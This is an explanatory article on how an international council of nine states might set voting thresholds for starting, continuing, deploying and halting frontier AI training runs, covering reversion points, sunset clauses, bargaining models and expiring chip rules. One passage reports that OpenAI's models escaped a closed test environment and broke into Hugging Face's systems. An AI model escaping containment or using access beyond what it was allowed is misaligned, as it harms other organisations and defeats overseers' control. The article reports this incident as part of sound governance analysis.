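# Choosing voting thresholds for starting and stopping dangerous AI activity: supermajorities, defaults and vetoes

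## What a voting threshold decides, and whom it favours

A voting threshold is the number or share of votes that a motion needs to pass. Many parliaments, company boards and international organisations require a simple majority (more than half the votes) for ordinary business and a supermajority (a higher share, such as two thirds) for weightier matters like amending the founding document. The threshold also determines how few members can block a motion.

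Voting thresholds have become an issue for artificial intelligence because several proposals would have states jointly build the most capable AI systems (frontier models) or jointly halt work on them. A charter for either purpose needs a start threshold, the votes needed to begin or approve an activity, and a stop threshold, the votes needed to halt it once it is running. The two can differ. The case for deciding jointly is that a company or country that slows down alone may only hand the lead to its rivals, even if everyone would be safer slowing down at once. The title of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* refers to the standard example of this problem, in which each party does what is best for itself and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

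Talks between governments are at an early stage, and as of early December 2026 no joint laboratory exists. In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", urging the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown, though they did not ask any company to slow down yet, as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published a plan for slowing frontier development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk also called for a slower pace. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei ranked international agreements from most to least feasible, starting with a ban on obviously dangerous uses such as making biological weapons, then testing before release, then a speed limit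 on AI systems that improve themselves. Later that month the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents, according to statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to the US Treasury secretary in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump said that both leaders favoured "minimum guardrails", which they had not defined, and spoke against strong regulation the same day, as reported in BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for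 international agreement on four guardrails and promised to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's G20 presidency next year, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, but Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) identified no new laws by 2 December. None of these steps creates a body in which states vote on a training run, so evidence about such votes has to come from theory, experiments, international organisations that do other work, and the proposals.

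### The votes a joint laboratory would take

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is useful here because its proposal is fairly concrete. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. By AGI, or artificial general intelligence, it means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. An international AGI project is one that several governments sponsor and meaningfully oversee. Members would pay for it, contract the technical work out to one or more companies, and promise not to train any large model elsewhere without the project's approval. The draft treaty sets the threshold for a large model at 10²⁷ FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The proposal is modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications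 satellites. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes most of this research as work in progress that its researchers do not currently plan to take further, and Forethought warns in the note that many of the specifics are probably wrong.

Such a laboratory would face at least four separate votes. Events in 2026 give a fair idea of each, although a single company or government made those decisions.

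The members would first have to vote on starting a training run, the long computation in which a model acquires its abilities. Ya Libnan reported that Anthropic recently made such a decision alone when it delayed the main training of its next model by six weeks. During a run, the members might vote on whether to let it continue past a checkpoint. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed something close to this on 30 November, when they argued that laboratories should prove their safeguards before moving to the next level of capability.

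A vote to deploy would put the finished model to use. According to Nolan, US officials intervened at this stage over the summer because they judged that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had worrying capabilities, and OpenAI had to delay the full release and split the model into restricted tiers. A vote to halt would stop a run or withdraw a model already in use. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training, Axios reported. Votes to start and deploy take place when the laboratory is ready for them, but the need for a vote to halt can arise on any day.

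A charter can give each of these votes its own threshold, or leave one out by oversight. Forethought's draft requires two thirds of the votes for a list of major decisions, including deployment, the choice of contractor, limits on what values the model may have, and the release of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who holds them run it). Halting a run is not on the list, so it needs only a simple majority, like everything else the list omits. Separately, the leaders of all founding members would have access to kill switches at the data centres, but the draft does not set how many leaders must agree before one of them uses a switch. Unlike the other decisions, releasing weights has no matching vote to stop, because members cannot recall copies once they are public.

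### Nine members, and how few of them can block

From here on, the example is a council of nine states that votes on training and deploying a frontier model. Its members are the founding members in Forethought's draft: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share sensitive intelligence through the Five Eyes arrangement, and the other four matter to the supply of advanced chips. Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make China more likely to join later, and leaves China out because it presumes the United States would not accept Chinese membership. For now, each member of the council has one vote, although Forethought would weight votes by investment and give the United States 52% of them.

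Suppose, in general, that a council has *n* members with one vote each and that a motion needs *k* votes. The motion fails if it gets *k* − 1 votes or fewer, which happens whenever at least *n* − (*k* − 1) members withhold their support. So the blocking minority, the smallest group whose refusal defeats a motion, has

*n* − *k* + 1

members. For the council of nine this gives the following.

| Votes needed to pass | Share of the council | Members needed to block | Voting patterns that pass, out of 512 |
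|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 56% | 5 | 256 |
| 6 | 67% | 4 | 130 |
| 7 | 78% | 3 | 46 |
| 8 | 89% | 2 | 10 |
| 9 | 100% | 1 | 1 |

The first and third columns always add up to ten, so each extra vote needed to pass a motion means one fewer is needed to block it. The last column is based on all the ways nine members can each vote yes or no. The share of these patterns that pass a motion falls quickly as the threshold rises, from half at five votes to about a quarter at six and less than a tenth at seven. These shares should not be read as forecasts, because they give every pattern the same weight, and nine friendly governments looking at the same test results will often vote alike.

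In a council of nine, five is the only threshold at which the same number of members can pass a motion or defeat it. The term "blocking minority" is then slightly inaccurate, since five of nine is a majority. A council with an even number of members has no such threshold. With ten members, for example, a simple majority of six is needed to pass a motion, but five can defeat it.

Small differences in a charter's wording can change how many votes it takes to pass or block a motion. In a council of nine, "60%" and "two thirds" both require six votes, while "three quarters" comes to 6.75 and so requires seven. If a tenth state joins, a two-thirds rule rises to seven votes and four members can still block, but if the charter names the figure six, blocking now takes five. If the charter requires six votes out of nine members, abstaining or staying away has the same effect as voting no. If it requires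 two thirds of the votes cast and three members abstain, four of the remaining six can carry the motion.

Part of Forethought's own design gives each member one vote, so the table applies to it directly. Under the main proposal, a major decision needs the agreement of two thirds of the founding members as well as two thirds of the weighted votes. Six of the nine founders would have to agree to deployment, and any four could block it. If technically feasible, Forethought would also encrypt the model's weights and divide the parts among the founders, so that nobody could unlock them unless two thirds of the founders agreed.

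### What the blocking members get

The table gives the size of a blocking group but not what the group gets by blocking. That depends on the reversion point, which is what happens if no motion passes. The reversion point is often the same as the status quo, the state of affairs in force when the members vote, which is why people commonly describe supermajority rules as protecting the status quo. But the two can differ. Suppose the council has approved a training run until 31 March and meets on 1 March to consider an extension. The status quo is that the run is under way. If the extension fails, the permission expires at the end of the month and the run stops, so the reversion point is no run. If the council had given permission without an end date, the run would have continued after a failed motion.

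A supermajority rule makes motions harder to pass, so it favours the reversion point, which is whatever happens when a motion fails. The wording of the motion determines what counts as failure, so the effect of a threshold depends on that wording as well as on the size of the majority required.

When every motion in a nine-member body needs six votes, the wording of the motion can decide whether a run continues. Suppose a run is under way, and five members want it to stop while four want it to go on. If the motion is "the run shall halt", it gets five votes and fails, so the run goes on. If permission is about to expire and the motion is "the run shall continue", it gets four votes and fails, so the run stops. If one member changes sides, so that five want the run to go on, both motions still fail and the outcomes are the same as before. With a threshold of five and everybody voting, the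 wording would make no difference, because one side would always have five votes. Where starting and halting both take six votes, support from four or five members falls in the history-dependent range, in which an activity goes on if it is already running and stays off if it is not.

In the laboratory's four votes, a higher threshold for starting a run, continuing it or deploying the model favours members who would rather wait, because a failed vote leaves the computers idle or the model unreleased. A higher threshold for halting favours members who want to continue. A clause such as "all major decisions shall require seven votes" is cautious about starting a run, since any three members can block it. But if the clause also covers halting, any three members can keep a run going that the other six want to stop. A drafter who wants either caution or speed therefore cannot get it by moving every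 threshold in the same direction.

When members have equal votes, the rule doesn't favour any particular country. It helps whichever members prefer the reversion point in a given vote, so a state that blocks a launch may later be on the losing side of a motion to halt.

The reversion point also depends on rules outside the motion. Under Forethought's draft, members promise not to train above the compute limit without the project's approval, so if the council votes down a joint run and withholds approval for separate ones, no member may train above the limit. Without that promise, each member's companies could go ahead separately, and three cautious states that blocked one supervised run might end up with several unsupervised ones. The promise binds only the nine members, so a failed motion does not stop a run in China.

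## Choosing the default: what happens when a vote fails

How much support an activity needs depends on both the start threshold and the stop threshold, because once the activity is running, it continues unless enough voters vote to stop it. A drafter therefore has to choose the two numbers together, and adding them shows how they interact.

### Adding up the start and stop thresholds

Suppose a body has *n* members with one vote each, and starting an activity takes *k* votes while stopping it takes *h*. If *s* members want the activity to run, the other *n* − *s* want it off, and everyone votes accordingly, an idle activity starts when *s* is at least *k*. A running activity stops when *n* − *s* is at least *h*, so it continues as long as *s* is at least *n* − *h* + 1.

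Past decisions make no difference when these two levels of support are equal, that is, when

*k* + *h* = *n* + 1.

If *k* + *h* is greater than *n* + 1, the history-dependent range goes from *n* − *h* + 1 to *k* − 1 supporters, which is *k* + *h* − *n* − 1 levels of support. If *k* + *h* is less than *n* + 1, then at any level of support from *k* to *n* − *h*, the supporters have enough votes to start the activity and the remaining members have enough to stop it at once.

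For the council of nine the critical sum is ten. The table shows three pairs of thresholds, all with seven votes to start.

| Votes to start | Votes to stop | Sum | 0–2 want the run | 3–6 want it | 7–8 want it | All 9 want it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | 14 | Off | Stays as it was | On | On |
| 7 | 3 | 10 | Off | Off | On | On |
| 7 | 1 | 8 | Off | Off | Contradictory votes | On |

Under 7 and 7, a run that began with seven supporters can lose four of them after a bad test result and still continue. A halt is just as hard to reverse under such a rule, which is one reason the moratorium on commercial whaling has lasted. Under 7 and 3, the run stops as soon as three members want it to, whatever the council decided before. This pair favours "off" at every stage.

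If seven of nine member states can start a run and any one can halt it, the charter must also settle which vote prevails. Otherwise, the seven can restart the run the same afternoon. One option is for a halt to stand until all nine agree to resume, which raises the threshold for restarting to nine. Another is for a single member's halt to lapse after fourteen days unless three members confirm it. One state could then only pause the run, and the lasting thresholds would be seven to start and three to stop. Under either rule, the lasting thresholds add up to ten, so nine members cannot pass both votes at once.

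The condition also relies on everybody voting. Suppose that starting a run takes seven votes and stopping it takes three, and that six members want the run, two oppose it and one abstains. A new run does not start, because it has only six votes, but a run already under way continues, because only two members vote to stop it. Each abstention adds one level of support at which the outcome depends on whether the run is already under way. A drafter can prevent this by requiring seven votes to continue a run, instead of three to stop it.

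### How training changes the members' votes

The addition assumes a fixed number of supporters, but a training run can change that number without anyone learning anything new. If a run costs $1,000 million and one member thinks the finished model would be worth $700 million to the council, after allowing for the risks, that member votes against starting. Once the council has spent $400 million, finishing costs another $600 million, so the same member votes to continue. This reasoning is sound, because the $400 million is gone either way, and it doesn't depend on psychological attachment to the status quo. Thresholds that add up to ten therefore remove only the influence of history that comes from the voting rule.

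Members' preferences may also diverge as the work goes on. In *Collective Choice in Dynamic Public Good Provision*, Bowen, Georgiadis and Lambert modelled two agents who put effort into a project and jointly decide its size. As the project advances, the more efficient agent comes to want a smaller project than it did at first, and the less efficient agent a larger one. They did not study AI, but members of a joint laboratory who differ in efficiency could come to disagree in the same way about how long to keep training.

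Halting a run doesn't restore the situation before it either, because developers save copies of a model during training, known as checkpoints, and someone could steal a copy, train it further or use it. A clause that ends a permission should therefore specify whether the laboratory seals or deletes the saved copies. However, checkpoints also make a pause less disruptive, because the laboratory can resume from the last one and loses mainly the time its computers stood idle.

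The burden of making the case can also shift once a run starts. Beforehand, its advocates must propose it and explain why. Once it is under way, continuing looks like inaction, and the members who want to halt appear to be asking for a change. The permission can be worded so that those who want to continue must make the case instead.

### Three ways to write a permission

A charter can let a run continue until members stop it, let its permission expire unless they renew it, or make the run wait for approval at each checkpoint.

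| | Run until stopped | Expire unless renewed | Approval at each checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members needed to keep the run going, if every motion takes 7 of 9 votes | 3 | 7 on the renewal date, 3 between dates | 7 at the checkpoint, 3 between checkpoints |
| If the council fails to meet | The run continues | The run ends on the date | The run waits |
| What triggers the next vote | A member proposes a halt | The calendar | An amount of computation or a test result |

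At the renewal date, requiring seven votes to continue has the same effect as a stop threshold of three. Between renewals the ordinary stop threshold still applies, so an expiry clause does not replace a low stop threshold. If renewal is quarterly and halting takes seven votes, a run that drops from seven supporters to six the day after a renewal can continue for almost three months.

Calendar dates suit a model that is already in use and changes little. They suit training less well, because a model may become much more capable between two dates. Approval at checkpoints, which is close to what Altman and Brockman proposed, ties the vote to changes in the model, but it depends on choosing the right measure of those changes. If the council spaces the checkpoints too far apart, or if the tests miss something, a model can gain a dangerous ability that the council never voted on.

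Repeated approval also has drawbacks. If a run needed six approvals and each had an independent 90% chance of passing, it would finish only 53% of the time. Real votes would be less independent, so the true figure would probably be higher, but states deciding whether to invest would still consider the risk. With a threshold of seven, any three members would also have six chances to demand something in return for their votes. The worse the default is for the other members, the more they will concede, which also strengthens whoever writes the renewal motion.

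### Bargaining when today's decision is tomorrow's default

Economists and political scientists have studied the difference between continuing and expiring decisions mostly in public spending. Baron's *A Dynamic Theory of Collective Goods Programs* (1996) is an early model in which a legislature sets the size of one programme by majority vote in each session. The programme last enacted stays in force until the legislature changes it. The programme may grow or shrink before settling at the size preferred by the median legislator, who has as many colleagues wanting more as wanting less. Until then, legislators may choose a size other than the one they currently prefer to limit what a later legislature can do. The result applies to majority rule, a choice along a single dimension, and legislators whose preferences do not change.

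Changing circumstances make the problem worse. In *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo* (2011), Dziuda and Loeper modelled two players who choose between two policies in each of infinitely many periods. The current policy stays unless both agree to change it. In each period, a shock such as a recession changes how much each player gains from either policy, but one player always favours a given policy more than the other does. A player who gives up their favoured policy today will need the other's consent to get it back, so each player defends that policy unless the gain from switching today exceeds a certain cutoff.

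This defensive voting reinforces itself, because it produces more disagreement, which makes the current policy last longer and so more worth defending. In one numerical example, both players favour the same policy on average, one strongly and the other barely. Their preferences conflict in 34% of periods, but they vote against each other in 77%. If the players' preferences differ enough and the players are patient enough, they almost never agree on a change, even in periods when both would gain from it. Dziuda and Loeper's published version, *Dynamic collective choice with endogenous status quo* (2016), adds that under certain conditions even players with arbitrarily similar preferences can reach complete gridlock if they are patient enough.

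Dziuda and Loeper extended the model to any number of players, which connects it directly with the sum of the thresholds. If the nine states are ranked from the keenest on running the AI model to the least keen, a start threshold of seven means that the seventh state decides whether a run begins. With a stop threshold of seven, the third state decides whether it ends, because halting needs that state and the six ranked after it. The seventh state may therefore refuse a run that it would welcome today, because it couldn't stop the run later without the third. The third state may likewise refuse to halt after a worrying test, because restarting would need the seventh. *Gridlock and Inefficient Policy Instruments* (2018) makes the same point about legislation. A legislator whose vote is decisive for introducing a measure is less inclined to introduce it if someone else's vote will be decisive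 for repealing it.

If the thresholds are 7 and 3, the seventh state decides in both directions. It can vote on the merits each time because it can always reverse the decision when circumstances change. Dziuda and Loeper emphasise simple majority as the case where defensive voting disappears, but their proposition covers any rule under which the same member is decisive both ways. In a council with equal votes, this means *k* + *h* = *n* + 1. They assume that the members who lose a vote cannot immediately reverse it, which excludes rules like 7 and 1.

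Their 2011 paper also shows that building caution into a charter can have the opposite effect. In a three-member example, moving from policy L to policy R takes two votes but going back takes all three, so you would expect the rule to favour R. Under simple majority, L is in force 69% of the time. The two-or-three-vote rule would reduce this to 55% if members voted on their current preferences. If members look ahead, it raises the figure to 99.96%, because those who sometimes prefer L are afraid of getting stuck with R.

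The same logic applies when starting and stopping are swapped. If the council needed nine votes to start a run and five to halt one, the states keenest to run the model might refuse to halt it even after a warning, because a single objector could prevent a restart. The cautious rule could therefore keep the model running longer. One numerical example shows that this can happen, but doesn't show that it usually does. Still, it gives drafters a good reason to lower the stop threshold whenever they raise the start threshold, for instance from five to three when the start threshold rises from five to seven.

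Some of the assumptions fit AI training poorly. Dziuda and Loeper assume that current policy does not affect later preferences, but money spent on training does. They also assume that members cannot pay one another for votes and can reverse any decision later if enough of them agree. A catastrophe could not be reversed, which gives a cautious state another reason to refuse a training run even if the thresholds are well matched.

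Making permissions expire removes the reason for the defensive voting. If the default is the same in every period, regardless of the last decision, members gain no bargaining advantage by keeping the current policy, so they vote on their current preferences. Dziuda and Loeper therefore support automatic sunset clauses, which end a measure on a set date unless the legislature renews it. They prove that some fixed default, chosen to suit the prevailing conditions, yields at least as much total welfare as letting each decision become the next default. If the fixed default must be the same in all conditions, letting decisions carry over can occasionally do slightly better. Individual members may also resist expiry, because each may prefer a different fixed default.

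Some decisions should continue by default. *Mandatory versus Discretionary Spending* (Bowen, Chen and Eraslan, 2014) models two parties that divide a fixed budget each period between a public good and payments to themselves. It compares public spending that continues until the parties change it with spending that lapses each period. Spending that continues by default produces more of the public good. Both parties also expect to do better under it when they are patient, power changes hands often and they do not disagree too much. The model assumes that the value of the public good stays stable. A council might apply the result to security, monitoring and incident reporting, which members would want to continue even if they disagreed about the next training run.

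*Efficiency of Flexible Budgetary Institutions* (2016), by the same three economists and Jan Zápal, allows the value of the public good to change. Two parties must both agree to any new spending, and a randomly chosen party makes the proposal in each period. If all spending lapses by default, the amount depends too much on which party proposes, while if all spending continues, the parties may get stuck at an outdated level. With two periods, a permanent base plus a temporary addition solves both problems when the value of the public good is falling. With more periods, the parties need well-chosen expiry dates, and when the future is uncertain, they need a rule that adjusts spending to conditions.

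A laboratory would similarly have permanent permission for small runs, temporary permission for larger runs, and limits that tighten automatically after a failed test. The efficiency results assume that the parties can specify in advance what they will want in each situation. That is much harder for AI than for unemployment benefits, which some countries already tie to the unemployment rate.

### Voting on whether to continue a risky experiment

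The spending models leave out learning, which is a main reason for continuing a training run in stages. *Learning While Voting* (Strulovici, 2009 working version; published in *Econometrica* in 2010) models a group that can learn about a risky policy only by trying it. At every moment, an odd number of members choose by simple majority between a safe policy that gives everyone the same payoff and a risky one that is good for some members and worthless to others. Whether the risky policy is good for one member is independent of whether it is good for another. A member for whom it is good eventually receives a payoff from it and so learns that it is good. Members who have not yet received a payoff from it grow more doubtful as they continue to try it.

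A single person in this situation should keep experimenting for a while even at a loss, since the information may pay off later. Let *s* be the safe payoff per unit of time, *g* the average risky payoff if the policy is good, and *μ* the discount rate divided by the rate at which payoffs arrive. The person should continue until the probability that the policy is good falls to

*μs* / (*μg* + *g* − *s*).

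With *s* = 1, *g* = 2 and *μ* = 1, this is one third. Someone who looked only at immediate payoffs would give up at one half.

A group in which most members are still unsure gives up on a risky policy earlier than a single person would. Strulovici attributes this to members' fear of two outcomes. In the "loser trap," a member turns out to lose from the policy, but a majority of winners keeps it going for good. In "winner frustration," a member turns out to gain from the policy, but a majority of doubters ends it. Requiring unanimity for the risky policy removes the loser trap but worsens winner frustration, and requiring unanimity for the safe policy does the reverse. No fixed threshold produces the right amount of experimentation.

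Strulovici raises the number of votes needed to continue a policy over time, on a schedule set at the outset, because the number of known winners should grow if the policy is worth continuing. A council might require five votes to continue in the first month, six in the second and seven in the third. The group chooses afresh at every moment, so a policy that falls short of the current threshold ends, and there is never a range of vote counts where the outcome depends on past decisions.

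Two of the assumptions are reasons not to copy this schedule into a charter. In the basic model, the benefits are private and independent, but the worst dangers of a frontier AI model would threaten all nine states together. News in the basic model is also always good, so an uneventful month makes members more doubtful. In a training run, the informative news may be an accident, and an uneventful month would then be reassuring. When Strulovici allows for bad news of this kind, the group may experiment too little or too much, depending on where it starts. Manski's *Status Quo Deference and Policy Choice under Ambiguity* raises a related drawback of caution: a society that defers to existing policy may never learn whether an innovation works.

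There is little experimental evidence on the voting rule, and it does not favour the theoretical optimum. *Collective experimentation*, by Freer, Martinelli and Wang, tested a simplified version of the problem with groups in a laboratory. The theoretically optimal rule in that version prevents members from voting during the intermediate stages of the experiment, but simple majority did better. This is some reason to keep votes during a run, although the study did not test a threshold that rises over time.

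Payments between members may help more than any change of threshold. Bowen and Anesi found in *Policy Experimentation, Redistribution, and Voting Rules* that if members can redistribute even small amounts, they can reach the right amount of experimentation under any voting rule that gives nobody a veto. If any member has a veto, this takes larger transfers. A joint laboratory could make these transfers by sharing revenue or access to the model with states that expect to lose from it.

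### Chips that fall back on stricter rules

An expiry clause works only if the activity stops when the permission lapses. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes building expiry into AI chips. Each chip would carry a secure processor that enforces rules on what the chip may do. Every member of a small group of approvers, probably major states or blocs, would have to sign any change to the rules. Each set of rules would expire after a fixed period, for example three months. If nobody had installed a valid replacement by then, the chip would lock down.

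If a failed vote locked down every chip, the result would be so severe that any approver could extract concessions by threatening to withhold approval. Aarne and Petrie give the example of an approver that secretly finds a way around the restrictions on its own chips, then refuses to sign the next update so that everyone else's chips stop working. Their basic design therefore requires unanimity to change the rules but lets some fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, extend the existing ones.

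The fraction of approvers needed for an extension can be set too low or too high. If one signature is enough, an approver could agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. If extension takes a majority and there are only three approvers, two of them can threaten to withhold approval unless the third meets their demands. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips could report which rules they are running, and that signing devices could be built to stop anyone from approving two conflicting versions.

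Under a milder default, an expired chip could revert to a baseline ruleset instead of locking down. The baseline would be stricter than the normal rules but still allow small-scale computation and, ideally, most uses other than frontier research. Hospitals and businesses could then keep operating while the approvers argued, so an approver would gain less leverage by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie think such a baseline could make the separate extension procedure unnecessary. They also expect it to be technically very challenging in early versions of the chips, and they doubt that major states would accept being excluded from frontier research indefinitely.

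A baseline would make it easier for the council of nine to use expiry for deployment as well as training. Members may hesitate to let a permission lapse if that means switching off a model their public services depend on, but they could do so more easily if the model kept running with fewer abilities.

### When a regulator's silence permits or forbids release

The US Congress faces a similar choice for a national regulator. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), three serious bills on frontier AI would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations, and each would let the government block dangerous models. The bills differ in what happens if the regulator does nothing.

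The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so they could not release it if no decision were made. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the bill on 3 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues write that it would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach.

The SAFE AI Act appears to work the other way round. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, its sponsors describe "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models" that pose a serious and immediate danger, which suggests that developers are free to release models unless the regulator acts. The same is probably true of Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, which Hashim and colleagues call the least prescriptive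 of the three. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the original July version as concentrating on transparency, independent audits and incident reports.

Two earlier proposals would also have let the government intervene. A House bill in July would have authorised it to shut down or restrict risky models, Baeza Garcia reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (2026). Senate negotiators wanted to let the government block unsafe models and to impose a duty of care on AI companies, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

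The default matters most when a regulator cannot decide. If a commission split four to four over a new model, the model would stay unreleased under a law that requires approval, but would be released under a law that only allows the commission to block it. A staff shortage has the same effect as a tied vote. The default also determines who has a reason to press for a faster regulator, because delay harms the developer when release requires approval and harms the people exposed to the model's risks when it doesn't. A deadline can reverse the default, as when a law requires approval but treats sixty days without an answer as consent.

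## Setting a first threshold: the cost of being outvoted against the cost of delay

In a council of nine, start and stop thresholds of seven and three add up to ten, but so do six and four, or nine and one. To choose among such pairs, a drafter can use the standard approach in economics, which compares what a member loses when the others outvote it with what it loses when decisions take longer. *The Calculus of Consent* introduced this approach. In it, the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock asked what voting rules self-interested people would choose before they knew what the votes would be about.

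### External costs and decision costs

*A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, chapter 6 of Buchanan and Tullock (1962), begins with external costs, the costs a member expects from decisions taken against their will. In its example, a town pays for street repairs out of property taxes. If any resident could order repairs alone, each would have their own street mended, because they would get most of the benefit and pay a small part of the bill, and the town would spend too much on roads. Requiring two residents to agree would prevent some of this waste, and requiring three would prevent more. External costs reach zero when everyone must agree, because nobody would consent to a decision that left them worse off.

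Decision costs are the time, bargaining and delay needed to assemble the votes. They rise with the threshold, and fastest near unanimity. The eighth chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, explains why. Under a bare majority, if one member demands too much for its vote, the others can turn to someone else. Under unanimity they can't, so every member can hold out for most of the gain from the agreement. Even a slightly lower threshold makes holding out harder. In some towns, 20% of the property owners in an area can block a change to the zoning rules. A stubborn owner there will hesitate to refuse a fair offer, because too few others may object. Likewise, one state could hold up a deployment that needed all nine votes, but it would need a partner if eight were enough.

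The best threshold for a member minimizes the sum of the two costs. Buchanan and Tullock find nothing special about one half, and they expect a sensible constitution to use several thresholds. When a decision could take away someone's property, external costs stay high until the threshold is close to unanimity, so members will accept a lot of bargaining to be protected. For ordinary public services, they will accept a lower threshold. The rule also affects whether members should decide jointly at all, since a member is better off under a bad enough rule if everyone acts separately instead.

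### Working out a threshold for deployment

Suppose one member of the council opposes deploying a model, and each of the other eight independently favours it with probability one half. If deployment requires five votes, the others outvote this member whenever at least five of them favour it, which happens in 93 of the 256 possible voting patterns, or 36.3% of the time. Suppose also that an unwanted deployment would cost the member 1,000 units, and that decision costs rise from 5 to 100 units as the threshold rises. These inputs are illustrative.

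| Votes needed to deploy | Chance of being outvoted | Expected loss | Decision costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.363 | 363 | 5 | 368 |
| 6 | 0.145 | 145 | 10 | 155 |
| 7 | 0.035 | 35 | 20 | 55 |
| 8 | 0.004 | 4 | 40 | 44 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The total is lowest at eight votes. Requiring a ninth would remove the last 4 of expected loss but add 60 in decision costs. If the member expected a cost of 90 from every country developing AI separately, it would gain by joining a council that required seven or eight votes and lose under any other threshold in the table.

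The result doesn't depend much on the exact size of the loss. With these decision costs, requiring eight votes has the lowest total cost for any loss between 640 and 15,360. Requiring seven does just below that range, and requiring unanimity does above it. A drafter who can estimate the loss only to within a factor of ten may therefore get a usable answer.

The other members' behaviour matters more. If each of the eight favours deployment with probability 0.8, the chance that all eight do is 17%. The total at eight votes rises to 208, and unanimity becomes the rule with the lowest total. The effect is similar if the governments tend to vote alike, because one that disagrees will often be alone.

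The costs in the table are also those of a member that already opposes the motion. When the members write the charter, each can expect to favour some deployments and oppose others. If a member expects to oppose half of them, it bears the external costs half as often but the decision costs every time, so its best threshold is seven.

### Working out a threshold for a halt

The same method can give a very different threshold for a halt. Suppose one member wants a run to continue, and each of the others has a one-half probability of favouring a halt. A halt, which this member would consider needless, would cost it either 50 or 100. Decision costs are zero if one member can halt the run alone, because it can act at once. They rise steeply as more votes are required, because the run may do harm while members gather them.

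| Votes needed to halt | Chance of being outvoted | Decision costs | Total if a needless halt costs 50 | Total if it costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.996 | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| 2 | 0.965 | 5 | 53 | 101 |
| 3 | 0.855 | 10 | 53 | 96 |
| 4 | 0.637 | 25 | 57 | 89 |
| 5 | 0.363 | 60 | 78 | 96 |

Doubling the cost of a needless halt moves the best threshold from one vote to four. The jump is large because the totals for these thresholds are close together. If a needless halt costs 50, any threshold from one to four comes within 7 of the lowest total, so the case against five votes is stronger than the case for choosing one vote over two, three or four.

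That leaves room to match the two thresholds. Eight votes to deploy and one to halt add up to nine, which allows contradictory votes when exactly eight members want the model in use. Eight and four add up to twelve, so with six or seven supporters the outcome depends on whether the model is already in use. Eight and two add up to ten, which avoids both problems. If a needless halt costs 50, requiring two votes to halt instead of one adds only about 3 to the total. If it costs 100, requiring two instead of four adds about 13, which may be too much to accept for consistency.

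The US Supreme Court's long-standing rule for taking cases is a precedent for stop thresholds below one half. Four of the nine justices can decide that the court will hear a case, and Dougherty, Edward and Ragan (2013) point out in *The Value of Formalism* that the other five cannot reverse this decision. They are answering the economist Dennis Mueller, who argued that thresholds of one half or less raise decision costs because a body can pass a motion and then its opposite. Mueller's argument therefore applies to a low stop threshold only if the charter lets an equally small group restart the run.

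To replace the illustrative numbers, a drafter would have to estimate:

- how likely the other members are to approve a deployment or a halt, and how often they would vote together
- what each member would lose from a deployment or a halt it opposed
- how many rounds of redrafting each threshold would require, and what a week of delay costs in idle computers and lost revenue
- what harm a run could do between the first warning and the vote that stops it.

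Past contracts and negotiations can give some idea of the third item. The potential harm from a dangerous model matters most and is much harder to estimate. Rae, whose work is discussed next, doubted that the two kinds of cost could be added on a single scale. It is probably best to repeat the calculation with a wide range of losses and see which thresholds do badly across the whole range.

### Counting the harm from motions that fail

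The philosopher Brian Barry and the political scientist Douglas Rae objected that this way of counting is lopsided, because it treats a member as harmed when the group acts against that member's wishes but not when a few others block something the member needs. In the deployment table, unanimity has no external costs, even though it might prevent the deployment of a very useful model. For a vote to halt a run, unanimity would again have no external costs, even though eight members might be unable to stop a run they thought would kill their citizens.

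Rae (1969), in *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice*, counted a member as disappointed both when a motion it favours fails and when one it opposes passes. Rae assumed that each member is equally likely to vote yes or no, that members vote independently, and that every disappointment is equally bad. For a member of the council of nine, the chances of disappointment are as follows.

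| Votes needed to pass | Chance that a motion the member opposes passes | Chance that a motion it favours fails | Chance of not getting its way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.363 | 0.363 | 0.363 |
| 6 | 0.145 | 0.637 | 0.391 |
| 7 | 0.035 | 0.855 | 0.445 |
| 8 | 0.004 | 0.965 | 0.484 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.996 | 0.498 |

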